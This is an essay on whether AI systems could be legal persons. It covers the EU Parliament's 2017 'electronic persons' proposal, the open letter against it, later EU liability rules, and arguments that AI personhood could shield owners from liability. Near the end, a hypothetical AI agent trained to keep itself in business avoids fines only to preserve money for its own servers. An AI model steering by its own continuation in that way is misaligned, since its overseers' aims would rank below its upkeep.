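# Legal personhood for AI: bearing liability and holding rights

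## What legal personhood is and how it joins duties to rights

Legal personhood is the status of having rights or duties of one's own under a legal system. Human beings, companies, states and the United Nations have it, as does a river in New Zealand since 2017. Legal scholars have debated since the 1980s whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could have it too. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons".

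The argument draws on philosophers' distinction between moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for its actions. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, because its interests count for their own sake. Most adults are both, but a newborn is only a moral patient because it cannot yet wrong anyone.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent, a program that pursues tasks on its own over long periods. The agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Suppose it mishandled a wholesaler's orders, costing the wholesaler 200,000 euros, and the wholesaler asks a court to delete the agent and empty its account. Someone who has talked with the agent every day for years objects that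 deleting it would wrong it.

The wholesaler's claim concerns the program as a moral agent, or at least as a stand-in for one, and depends on whether it can answer for what it did and from what funds. The objection concerns the program as a moral patient, and depends on whether it has interests that deletion would set back. Evidence on one question does little to settle the other. A program with money in its account could pay the wholesaler without feeling anything, and a program that could suffer might be no more answerable for the lost orders than a two-year-old. Deciding whether the program is a legal person seems to settle both disputes at once, because a legal person ordinarily has both duties and rights.

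In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a legal person. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023), a survey of the philosophy of the subject, quotes the court's reasoning that personhood means both rights and duties, so chimpanzees, which cannot bear the duties, should not have the rights either. The court inferred from what chimpanzees cannot do as agents that nobody owes them these rights as patients. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) recounts the critics' reply that infants and people in comas bear no such duties but are still persons.

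### Persons, liability and standing

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. A juridical person is a non-human legal person, such as a company, that exists because a legal system provides for it. Nearly all juridical persons are groups of people acting together, though India has recognised temples as legal persons.

Liability is the legal duty to make good a harm, usually by paying damages. The victim ordinarily has to prove fault, such as carelessness. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm in the way the rule describes. Limited liability, by contrast, caps what the people behind an entity can lose. If ten investors put 10,000 euros each into a company and it collapses owing a million, each of them loses 10,000 euros and the creditors go without whatever the company cannot pay. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits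 of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) gives the usual justification for the cap, which is that it encourages investment. Chesterman also describes the usual safeguard, which is that a court can, in limited circumstances, look behind the company and hold its people liable. Lawyers call this piercing the veil.

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. An infant has standing but cannot sue alone, so a representative sues in the infant's name.

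Legislatures and courts decide which entities are legal persons, and their record gives cause for concern. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a wife had little legal status separate from her husband's. In the American slave states before the Civil War, enslaved people had very few of a person's rights. They could not make enforceable contracts, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes, and they could appeal their convictions. This history shows that the law can largely separate a person's duties from a person's rights, and that doing so can cause harm.

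### A person with only some rights and duties

The United Nations is the classic modern example of divided personhood. In December 1948, after what it called a series of tragic events affecting UN agents, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim reparation from a state responsible for injuries to those agents. States could bring such claims, but the UN Charter did not settle whether the UN could.

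In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered whether the UN could bring international claims. The Court began from the premise that legal persons within one system can differ in kind and in the extent of their rights, depending on what the community needs. The UN's member states had given it organs and special tasks, which it could hardly perform if every claim required joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. The Court therefore inferred that the UN had the capacity to bring claims, although the Charter did not expressly grant it. The judges held unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and by eleven votes to four that it could claim for damage to the person injured in its service.

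A state has every right and duty that international law recognises. The UN has those that its purposes and functions require. In the words of the International Court of Justice's summary, it has "a large measure of international personality" but is "certainly not a super-state". The judges worked out the UN's rights from its job and did not need to ask whether it could think or suffer. An entity can gain the power to sue well before anyone has a workable way of suing it. The General Assembly had asked the Court only about claims *by* the UN, so the opinion left open how anyone injured by the UN might bring a claim against it.

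Legal personhood granted on paper can also have little practical effect. A Virginia statute gives small delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian" when they use a pavement. The philosopher David Gunkel reads this as a real grant of rights, but Kurki's doubts are more convincing. A driver who crushed one of these robots would presumably compensate its owner, and the same statute also refers to the rights of bicycles. The wording seems to be a shortcut for applying pedestrian rules to a machine. Saudi Arabia's supposed grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia in 2017 had no clear legal effect, and Kurki considers it a marketing stunt.

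### Six cases side by side

The table shows the usual position in Western legal systems, and the river in it is New Zealand's Whanganui River. It is simplified, and the rules on children's liability in particular vary from country to country.

| | Can it owe damages? | Can it own property? | Can it sue? | Protected for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes, in person | Yes |
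| Infant | Generally not | Yes, with a representative in charge | Yes, through a representative | Yes |
| Company | Yes, from its own assets | Yes | Yes, through its officers | No, on most views |
| Whanganui River | Yes; a human office answers for it | Yes, but it cannot sell its bed | Yes, through people acting for it | Disputed |
| Animal under welfare law | No | No, with pet trusts a possible exception | Generally not | In part |
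| AI system today | No; its maker, owner or user answers | No | No | No |

The infant and the company are close to opposites. Courts generally don't hold an infant responsible for what it does, but they protect it for its own sake. A company pays its debts and signs contracts, but hardly anyone thinks that winding it up wrongs the company itself rather than its staff or shareholders. Some theorists hold that companies are moral persons as well as legal ones, but it is much easier to argue that a company is a moral agent, answerable for its own decisions, than that it is a moral patient.

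New Zealand's Whanganui River has all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person under section 14 of its statute, according to the Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*. Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, note that this includes the ability to sue those who harm it. Under the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, two people hold an office called Te Pou Tupua. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one of them, and a government minister nominates the other. The office is responsible for the river's liabilities, with one stated exception, but the office-holders are not personally liable if they act in good faith. The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, and nobody may sell, give away or mortgage them. This protects the river well, but it also makes the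 river's largest asset of little use to creditors, who could not force a sale of the riverbed.

Whether animals have rights depends on what a right is. Under the will theory, holding a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a creditor can demand payment of a debt or waive it. Animals cannot do this, so they have no rights under this theory. Under the interest theory, a right exists wherever another's duty serves the holder's interests, so a ban on cruelty already gives animals rights, though rather limited ones. An AI program that can demand or waive a payment might qualify for rights under the will theory even without feelings, but fail to qualify under the interest theory because it has no interests to serve.

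Chesterman writes that AI systems, for now, "remain tools and property". They already enter into contracts, for example in automated trading, and statutes such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make those contracts valid without treating the software as a person. When the software makes a mistake, whoever was using it bears the consequences. The wholesaler's case is hard because the person who was using the software is dead.

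### Four ways of dividing the bundle

Several writers have tried to break legal personhood down, each in a different way. Kurki classifies the rights and duties that make it up, while Chesterman classifies the reasons for granting it. Leibo and colleagues ask whether an obligation is owed by an entity or to it. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor consider how many rights or duties something needs before it counts as a person. None of these distinctions quite matches the one between agent and patient.

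Kurki compares legal personhood to ownership, in that both are clusters of separate legal positions, or "incidents", and a person doesn't need to have all of them. Passive incidents require no ability to act. They include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, legal standing, and the status of a crime victim. Active incidents require some understanding of the legal world: the power to make contracts without a representative, and responsibility in criminal law and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Infants have the passive incidents, and adults have both kinds.

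For humans, passive incidents match being a moral patient and active incidents match being a moral agent. But companies hold property and have standing, both passive incidents, without being patients, while animals can suffer and have almost none of the passive incidents. A passive incident is therefore something a patient could use, but having one is no evidence of being a patient. Kurki allows for this by separating the cases for giving an AI system rights for its own sake, letting it trade, and making it answer for harm. The case for letting it trade requires neither a moral patient nor, on the face of it, a moral agent.

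Chesterman divides the reasons for granting personhood into instrumental and inherent ones. Instrumental reasons appeal to convenience, such as having someone to sue, while inherent reasons appeal to what the entity deserves. Either kind of reason can support granting rights or imposing duties. The division is therefore different from the one between agents and patients, although the 2026 chapter makes them sound alike by restating Chesterman's contrast as "who can act" and "who ought to matter". Lawmakers can give a river rights for an instrumental reason, to make a conservation rule easier to enforce. One could also argue for holding an AI system responsible because it deserves to be treated as a responsible being, which is an inherent reason for imposing a duty.

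Chesterman also conflates the requirements for moral patients and moral agents when setting the bar for inherent personhood. A machine would have to experience the world, feel obligation and be able to explain why it acts. A moral patient needs the first of these. The other two are requirements for agency that no infant could meet, so the test is open to the objection critics raised against the chimpanzee ruling. The test may be sensible for full personhood, but it is too strict for protection from being wronged.

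Legal personhood can be divided by the direction of its obligations, which is the simplest division and perhaps the most useful for drafting a law. Leibo and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, distinguish obligations an entity owes from obligations owed to it. They model the first kind on the ship in maritime law. A claimant who cannot reach a distant or well-hidden owner can have the ship itself arrested, and a court can order its sale to pay the judgment. They propose that a court could similarly seize an ownerless AI agent's capital or "arrest" its software. They model the second kind on the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor, and imagine a community coming to feel the same way about an AI "elder" that has taught its children for generations.

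Neither model requires the entity to be a moral agent or a moral patient. Nobody blames the ship, and the duties to the elder arise from its place in the community, whether or not it can feel anything. Leibo and colleagues intend this, since they treat personhood as a tool that societies make for practical purposes and want to avoid disputes about consciousness that they regard as intractable. This approach works well for the wholesaler, but it doesn't address the concern of the person who objects to the deletion. That objection is about harm to the agent, and it would be just as serious if the community found the agent useless. Slaveholding societies, for example, found it useful to withhold personhood from people they were wronging.

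The number of rights or duties a legal person needs is the question least connected to the distinction between agents and patients. On what Novelli and colleagues call the singularist view, a single right or duty, or the capacity to hold one, is enough. Protected animals, trees and rivers would then all qualify, though most lawyers do not call them legal persons. On the cluster view, a legal person needs a large set of legal roles, measured against those of an ordinary adult. Either view can be applied to agents or patients, but the cluster view yields two quite different templates for AI. An AI system treated like a child would be protected from harm but could not contract or sue by itself, which is the template for a patient. An AI system treated like a company could contract and sue but would have little protection, which is the template for something that acts and pays.

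Novelli and colleagues doubt that facts about AI will settle which template to use. Some AI systems are already rational if rationality means elementary planning, but they may not be under a more demanding definition, and there is no agreed threshold. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to hold back unless legislators act first.

A legislature would find it hard to give an AI system duties without rights. Chesterman points out that an AI person with no rights could not pay damages, because it could not own property. Paying them from a central fund would amount to insurance. Kurki adds that the system would have to be able to take part in transactions, and that ownership tends to bring standing to sue, because an owner needs some way to defend its property. So for the wholesaler to recover 200,000 euros from the agent, the agent must first hold the money, and someone must be able to go to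 court in its name if a thief takes it. Companies have these same rights, which keep the money where creditors can reach it but would not prevent the deletion.

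## The European Parliament's electronic persons and the open letter against them

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study six ways of providing a defendant with money when a robot causes harm. The last option on the list was to make robots electronic persons. The resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), was not binding, because Parliament can request a law but the Commission decides whether to propose it. It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

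### Harm that nobody has to pay for

Suppose a self-learning gardening robot starts a fire that burns down the house next door, causing €1,000,000 of damage. The neighbour can sue the robot's owner, but the owner was not careless if they followed the manual and could not have foreseen the fire. The neighbour can also sue the manufacturer. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, the neighbour need not prove carelessness but must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the fire. The manufacturer may answer that the robot had no defect when it left the factory and learned the behaviour later.

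Parliament set out this problem in recitals AB to AI of the resolution's opening list of reasons. The more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as simple tools of their makers, owners or users. Existing rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it, but a robot that learns from its own experience is partly unpredictable. In recital AF, Parliament concluded that the existing rules would not suffice for robots that make autonomous decisions, because those rules would not identify who must pay compensation.

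That conclusion is too strong, because Parliament had already accepted in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. If a legislature made owners strictly liable, the neighbour could sue the owner, however unpredictable the robot was. The gap was in rules that depend on fault or a provable defect, and creating a new kind of legal person is only one way to fill it.

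### The six options

Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted the resolution for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Paragraph 59 asks the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions", such as:

- a) compulsory insurance, which producers or owners of certain robots would have to buy, as car owners do;
- b) a compensation fund, which would pay when no insurance covers the damage;
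- c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a fund, or who joins others in buying insurance;
- d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee and regular contributions;
- e) a public register, in which anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for property damage;
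- f) in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Option (b) is unfinished in the adopted text, where the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation but no second purpose follows. The first draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), included a second purpose, which was to allow financial operations "in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. A robot with such a fund would in effect have been earning and holding money, much like the agent in the wholesaler's case.

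The register makes most sense alongside a cap on liability. A firm hiring the gardening robot could check the register, see that the robot's fund holds only €200,000, and ask for a bigger guarantee. The neighbour has no chance to do the same, because they never chose to deal with the robot.

### Who pays for the fire

The table uses the same fire and assumes that the robot's fund holds €200,000, the insurance policy covers the full amount, the owner can pay, and the electronic person has nothing except the fund. In a second version of the accident, the total is still €1,000,000, made up of €400,000 for damage to the house and €600,000 in compensation for the neighbour's burns. This split matters because paragraph 52 would forbid any future law to restrict damages for anything other than property merely because a non-human caused the harm.

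| Arrangement | €1,000,000 of property damage | €400,000 of property damage and €600,000 for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer pays everything | Insurer pays everything |
| Limited liability with a fund | Fund pays €200,000; neighbour bears €800,000 | Fund pays €200,000 for the house and the contributors pay €600,000 for the injuries; neighbour bears €200,000 |
| Electronic person liable *instead of* owner and maker | Robot pays €200,000; neighbour bears €800,000 | Robot pays €200,000; neighbour bears €800,000 |
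| Electronic person liable *alongside* the owner | Robot pays €200,000 and owner pays €800,000 | Robot pays €200,000 and owner pays €800,000 |

The neighbour does best under insurance, which robot owners pay for through their premiums. But the policy has to cover any harm the robot causes. If it covered only harm for which the owner was already liable, the neighbour would still get no compensation when no one was liable. If the owner had broken the law by not buying insurance, the fund would pay its €200,000 and the neighbour would have to find someone liable for the rest.

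In the first version, limited liability moves most of the loss from the people who chose to use the robot to someone who did not. The injured neighbour fares better, because the cap applies only to the house. Option (c) is unclearly worded, but it might also require contributors to insure jointly, in which case any insurance payout would reduce the shortfall.

The electronic person owes the full €1,000,000 in both versions, because paragraph 59(f) makes it responsible for "any damage" and sets no cap. But a court cannot collect €1,000,000 from a debtor that has €200,000. Paragraph 52 protects the size of the neighbour's claim, not the debtor's ability to pay it. An electronic person that replaced the human defendants would therefore be worse for an injured neighbour than the openly capped scheme.

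Parliament left open whether the robot would be sued instead of its owner and maker or alongside them, and the outcome depends almost entirely on which. If alongside them, the neighbour would get full compensation, but personhood would have contributed only a €200,000 fund, which option (b) could provide without making the robot a person.

### Did Parliament propose rights for robots?

Delvaux's draft of 31 May 2016 went further than the text Parliament adopted, describing electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations, including that of making good any damage". The Legal Affairs Committee removed the reference to rights before the plenary vote. The committee's version of January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, already has the adopted wording of paragraph 59(f), including the words "in the long run".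 The Irish Times' *EU report calls for European robotics agency* covered the committee's vote but still quoted the draft.

The committee made other changes in the same direction. The draft had called it "more and more urgent" to ask whether robots should have a legal status, and had raised the possibility of a new legal category with its own "rights and duties". The committee kept that possibility but deleted the mention of rights and duties. It also cut a passing reference to robots that might one day become self-aware, the closest the draft came to treating a robot as a possible moral patient.

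The committee also reversed a rule about responsibility. In the draft, the more a robot could learn or act by itself, the less responsibility other parties would bear, though a long "education" would increase its teacher's share. Under paragraph 56 of the adopted text, more autonomy and longer training both increase the trainer's responsibility. The paragraph ends with a statement, absent from the draft, that for now responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Under the draft's rule, other parties would have borne less responsibility as robots improved, and an electronic person would have been the obvious party to bear the rest.

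Parliament asked the Commission to study a legal status for robots defined by a duty to pay for damage they cause. That duty would have brought some rights with it, but only the kind a company has, such as owning property. The proposal did not include rights for the robots' own sake, such as protection from deletion or mistreatment.

Members disagreed about electronic persons even before the vote. The record of the debate, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), opens with Delvaux telling members that robots are not human beings and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such. Dita Charanzová, who spoke for the consumer protection committee, still wanted Parliament to reject electronic persons as "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, for the industry committee, objected to both strict liability and electronic personality, arguing that people would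 not be active, responsible users of robots if the law moved all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers. Carlos Moedas, answering for the Commission, promised only to consult widely and to review the existing product liability rules.

### The open letter

A year later, the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, feared that it might include legal personality for autonomous robots. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign a letter against the idea. In *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, Delcker (2018) counted 156 signatories from 14 countries that April, including computer scientists, law professors, chief executives, and the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status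 of Robots* (2018), written by a signatory.

The signatories first attacked the claim that victims would be unable to prove liability. They thought it rested on an "overvaluation" of what the best robots could do, a poor grasp of self-learning, and ideas taken from science fiction and sensational press announcements. Part of this criticism concerned the robots of 2018 and weakens as robots improve. The objection about liability holds up better, because autonomous behaviour does not by itself require making the robot responsible. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, "but we do not hold the cat legally responsible". The law can make a person answer for something unpredictable, as Parliament itself had accepted in recital AD.

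Nevejans and Sharkey also told Delcker that personhood would let manufacturers escape responsibility. On the figures above, manufacturers would escape it if the robot replaced them as the defendant, but not if the robot were sued alongside them.

The letter argues that a robot's legal status could not follow any of three existing models. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reprints this argument in full.

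The signatories opposed basing a robot's legal status on that of a natural person because the robot would then hold human rights, such as dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, which would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. This is a good reason not to give robots the status of human beings, but nobody in Parliament had proposed doing so. The law could make a robot liable for damages without making it a citizen, just as companies are liable without being citizens in the way people are. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was also circular, since it amounts to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. He agreed that robots at the time had no moral standing but did not want to rule it out for later ones.

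The signatories rejected the legal entity, such as a company, as a model for robots because it has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, and a robot does not. This is a fair description of companies, but a legislature can appoint people to fill that role, as New Zealand did when it created an office to act for the Whanganui River. Delvaux had a similar idea, and told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it.

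The last model was the trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories called it extremely complex and said it would not solve the problem of liability, because a human trustee would still ultimately be responsible. But the law can separate managing a robot's property from being liable for its debts. A trustee might manage the robot's fund and defend it in court without having to pay its debts personally. Still, the objection poses a difficulty for any version of electronic personhood, because if a human has to act for the robot anyway, lawmakers need a reason not to make that human pay.

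If personhood can be divided, there are more options than the three models. Parliament had mentioned a fourth in recital AC, a new category with its own features, and the International Court of Justice had accepted something comparable in 1949 when it matched the UN's rights to its tasks. A legislature could let a robot own a fund, owe damages and appear in court through a representative, and give it no other rights or duties. The letter therefore does not show that electronic persons are legally impossible. The practical case against them is stronger, because compulsory insurance pays the neighbour in full without creating a new kind of person.

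The RENFORCE account adds two practical doubts from a seminar in Utrecht. One is whether the EU has the power to create such a status, since it would mean a new body of European civil law. The other concerns Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence". Even a very simple program takes decisions in some sense, and no robot is free of influence from its builders, so the definition doesn't give courts a workable way to tell a robot that is an electronic person from one that is merely a product.

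### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered the letter within days, on 13 April 2018. Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, reports her reply that the resolution asked the Commission to study a legal status but did not call for one, and that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights. She thought the experts had read only part of the text, which surprised her because some of them had apparently contributed to it. She personally preferred a different solution, which places liability on whoever is best able to prevent the risk.

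The documents mostly support Delvaux's reply. The draft and the committee's report each have an annex listing what the requested law should contain, which includes compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but not electronic persons. The draft also recommended strict liability as the general rule. But Delvaux had been warmer about electronic personhood than the reply implies. In *A European perspective on robot law*, an interview with Weng, Delvaux called an "e-personality" for self-learning robots "a possible way forward". By April 2018 Delvaux was telling Delcker that Parliament might conclude it was "not a good idea", and that the main aim had been to start a public debate.

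Parliament had asked who should pay for accidents, but the debate that followed was largely about rights. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) is a typical headline.

### What the EU did instead

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. According to the National Law Review, its first response, in May 2017, concerned product liability, product safety, and certification and insurance for autonomous cars. Its AI strategy of 25 April 2018 left out electronic personality. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* describes the strategy as a "blocking wall" for the idea, at least for the time being.

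In 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons and bodies could and should answer for the harm these systems caused. The group also noted that an electronic person would need its own funds to be worth suing, and that those funds would in effect cap what victims could recover (see the table above).

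Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons in October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, members stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, since someone had nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that caused the harm. They asked instead for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. The law would cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. This proposal kept two of the options from 2017, compulsory insurance and limited liability, in a new form.

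The Commission did not adopt that scheme either. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which kept the requirement of fault but made cases easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The European consumer organisation BEUC, ARTICLE 19, Mozilla and other groups objected in a joint letter, which BEUC published as *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) and CDT as *AILD withdrawal Joint Open Letter* (2025). The letter argues that most people harmed by an AI system find it very difficult or impossible to prove that its faulty behaviour was the cause, which is close to the problem Parliament had described eight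 years earlier.

In October 2024 the EU adopted a new directive to replace the product liability directive of 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. Its preamble makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

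The gardening robot's manufacturer would therefore find it much harder to argue that the robot picked up its dangerous behaviour after leaving the factory. If the court found a defect, the neighbour could recover the full €1,000,000 from the manufacturer, since there would be no cap, and the robot would not need to be an electronic person. If the court found no defect, the neighbour would have to rely on national law, and the claim would turn on whether the owner was at fault. The new directive would not help the wholesaler, because it compensates human beings for injury, damaged property and lost data, not businesses for losses from mishandled orders.

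## Bryson, Diamantis and Grant on why an AI person could escape accountability

The EU's expert group warned in 2019 that an electronic person would be worth suing only if it had money of its own. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant had made a broader version of this objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), published the same year as Parliament's resolution. They accept that a legislature could make a machine a legal person and choose its rights and duties. They argue against doing so because the machine's victims would struggle to hold it to account and morality doesn't require the change.

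### What a legal system is for

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant treat legal personhood as a useful fiction, so they ask whether extending it to AI would serve the purposes of a legal system. They name three:

1. to further the material interests of the legal persons it recognises;
2. to enforce moral rights and duties that are weighty enough;
3. to prefer human beings when their moral rights conflict with equally weighty moral rights of another kind of entity.

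Bryson, Diamantis and Grant admit that their preference for humans is a mild form of speciesism, since it favours humans only when the competing moral claims are equally strong. If a robot had a strong moral claim not to be destroyed and its owner merely wanted the cupboard space, the preference would not justify destroying it.

The first purpose is more questionable because it counts only the interests of those the law already recognises. On that purpose alone, a married woman under coverture would have had little basis for claiming legal personhood. The second purpose corrects this because it counts her moral rights, which were weighty whatever her legal status. The moral case for AI personhood therefore depends on whether AI systems have moral rights or will have them.

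### Why they see no moral need for AI persons

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubt that robots will have moral rights. Philosophers disagree about what gives any being moral rights. Many people suggest consciousness, but they use the word to mean different things. Some define it to include being owed moral consideration, which makes the test circular. In 2017 there was no wide agreement that any robot passed a plausible test.

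Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also argue that nobody has to build an AI system with moral rights. Governments could ban such systems, as they might ban human cloning, or allow only individuals to build them, on a small scale, and keep them out of commerce. Even if someone mass-produced robots with moral rights, lawmakers would have to check whether legal rights for robots would conflict with the rights of existing persons.

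This is a good argument about what to build, but it doesn't help a court decide how to treat a machine that already exists. Parents don't owe a child any less because they could have chosen not to have one. The argument doesn't support Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's conclusion that synthetic entities should never become persons "either in law or fact". If an AI system turned out to be a moral patient, the second of their purposes would be a reason to give it some legal protection. Their case is stronger on the drawbacks of AI personhood.

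### People hiding behind an AI person

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think the most likely abuse is that people would use an AI person as a liability shield, and they expect people to design robots for this purpose. A firm that expected lawsuits could give the risky work to a robot with its own legal personality. In the garden fire, a robot that replaced its owner as the defendant would pay the neighbour €200,000 of the €1,000,000 owed, and the owner would keep the profits from the robot's work.

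Courts sometimes prevent this by piercing the veil, but they need a legal basis to do so. In 1926 an American and British tribunal heard a claim concerning the Cayuga, a Native American people who had legal personality in New York but not under international law. The tribunal considered the Cayuga as individuals despite this lack of international status. It could do so because the treaty governing the case required it to apply principles of fairness.

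The creditors of the International Tin Council had no such help. According to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, a group of states set up the Council, an international organisation, and used it to try to corner the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily, and when the price of tin collapsed, it could not pay its debts. The creditors could not sue the Council in an English court, and a judgment against it would have been worthless anyway, so they tried to make the member states pay.

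The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected the creditors' claim in October 1989. The creditors had contracted with the Council, not its members. Parliament had given the Council the legal capacities of a corporate body, and none of the precedents the creditors cited showed that this made the members liable for its debts. The creditors also could not identify a general principle of English law, or plausible evidence of a rule of international law, that would have let the judges hold the member states liable. After the ruling, they could only hope that the states would choose to pay.

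The case shows what can happen when lawmakers create a new kind of person without deciding who pays if it fails. A statute could avoid this problem for AI persons by making owners pay whatever their robots cannot. Leaving the matter to judges would be riskier, because they are cautious about piercing the veil even where the law allows it. The American legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared veil piercing to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

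### An AI system with nobody behind it

Veil piercing also requires someone behind the legal person whom a court can hold liable. A company has directors and shareholders, but an AI system might run for years without anyone instructing it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant ask who would represent it in court and what it would pay with. The law could require the system's creator to put money in an account, but the money could run out. When a human cannot pay, a legal system has other sanctions, from an apology to prison, but these would be unavailable, unsatisfying or ineffective against a robot. Careful programming would make accidents rarer but not eliminate them.

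Bryson restated the point more bluntly in a 2018 blog post. She argued that the law keeps order mainly by deterring people from doing wrong, and that compensation is secondary. A programmer can easily write "Don't put me in jail!" into a program, but cannot give it a human's dread of losing social status and years of a short life. In her view, punishing companies works only because the people who control them suffer too.

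Bryson would therefore fine or imprison whoever chose to let the system operate autonomously. Developers would have to document how they built and trained it, and logs would record what it perceived and decided. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* similarly places legal duties on the people who use an autonomous weapon, not on the weapon. It adds that these duties may become more significant as the weapon's autonomous functions become more sophisticated.

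### Which of these problems money can solve

The best reply to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant is that company law already deals with artificial persons that cannot feel shame or go to prison. Legislatures regulate companies through registers, capital requirements, compulsory insurance and named directors, and they could do the same for AI. A registrar could refuse to register an AI person until someone produced a €1,000,000 insurance policy and named a human representative, and could strike the AI off the register if the policy lapsed. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant partly concede this when they say that, with "very careful planning", people might find ways to hold robots accountable.

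These rules would remove several of the objections. An insurer could pay the neighbour once the robot's own money had gone, so an empty account is a problem only if the AI person is badly funded. Someone would appear in court for the AI person unless lawmakers forgot to appoint them. The AI person, like Parliament's electronic persons, would shield its owner and maker from liability only if it replaced them as the defendant.

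Legal uncertainty would affect every form of AI personhood, at least at first. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant point out that courts would have to work out how each existing rule applied to a robot. But courts would face the same task with any new kind of legal person, and precedents would gradually reduce the uncertainty.

Deterring harm is a more lasting difficulty than compensating for it. Insurance can compensate the neighbour for the fire, but someone also needs a reason to prevent the next one. A human owner has that reason because the premium will rise. An AI system with no owner would pay the premium from its own account, and Bryson would reply that losing the money means nothing to it.

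That reply is too strong as a claim about behaviour. An AI agent trained to keep itself in business might avoid fines, whether or not it minds them, because they leave it less money for servers. But this would depend on how its developers had trained it, and developers who lose nothing when it causes harm have little reason to train it well. The deterrence objection therefore applies to every AI person whose accidents cost no human anything, however large its fund.

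As with Parliament's options, insurance and registration do not require AI personhood. Personhood adds something only when a victim has no owner, maker or operator left to sue.

### Cheap entities and shared defects

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that ordinary capital rules would not work well for AI persons (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He treats personhood as a way to separate one entity's assets from another's and limit its owner's losses, and asks when the people behind the AI would still take enough care to prevent harm.

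AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. Suppose a gardening firm has ten robots and €2,000,000. If it keeps everything in one company, the neighbour can recover the full €1,000,000. If it makes each robot a legal person with €200,000, the neighbour can recover only €200,000 and cannot claim the other €1,800,000. Putting two robots in each entity raises the payment only to €400,000, which illustrates Zucca's point that even entities with a few units keep most of the protection from liability. All three arrangements would comply with a rule requiring €200,000 for every robot.

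Ordinary firms can also split themselves into subsidiaries, but they have to set up and run each one. Software could create thousands of AI entities in an afternoon if the law allowed it.

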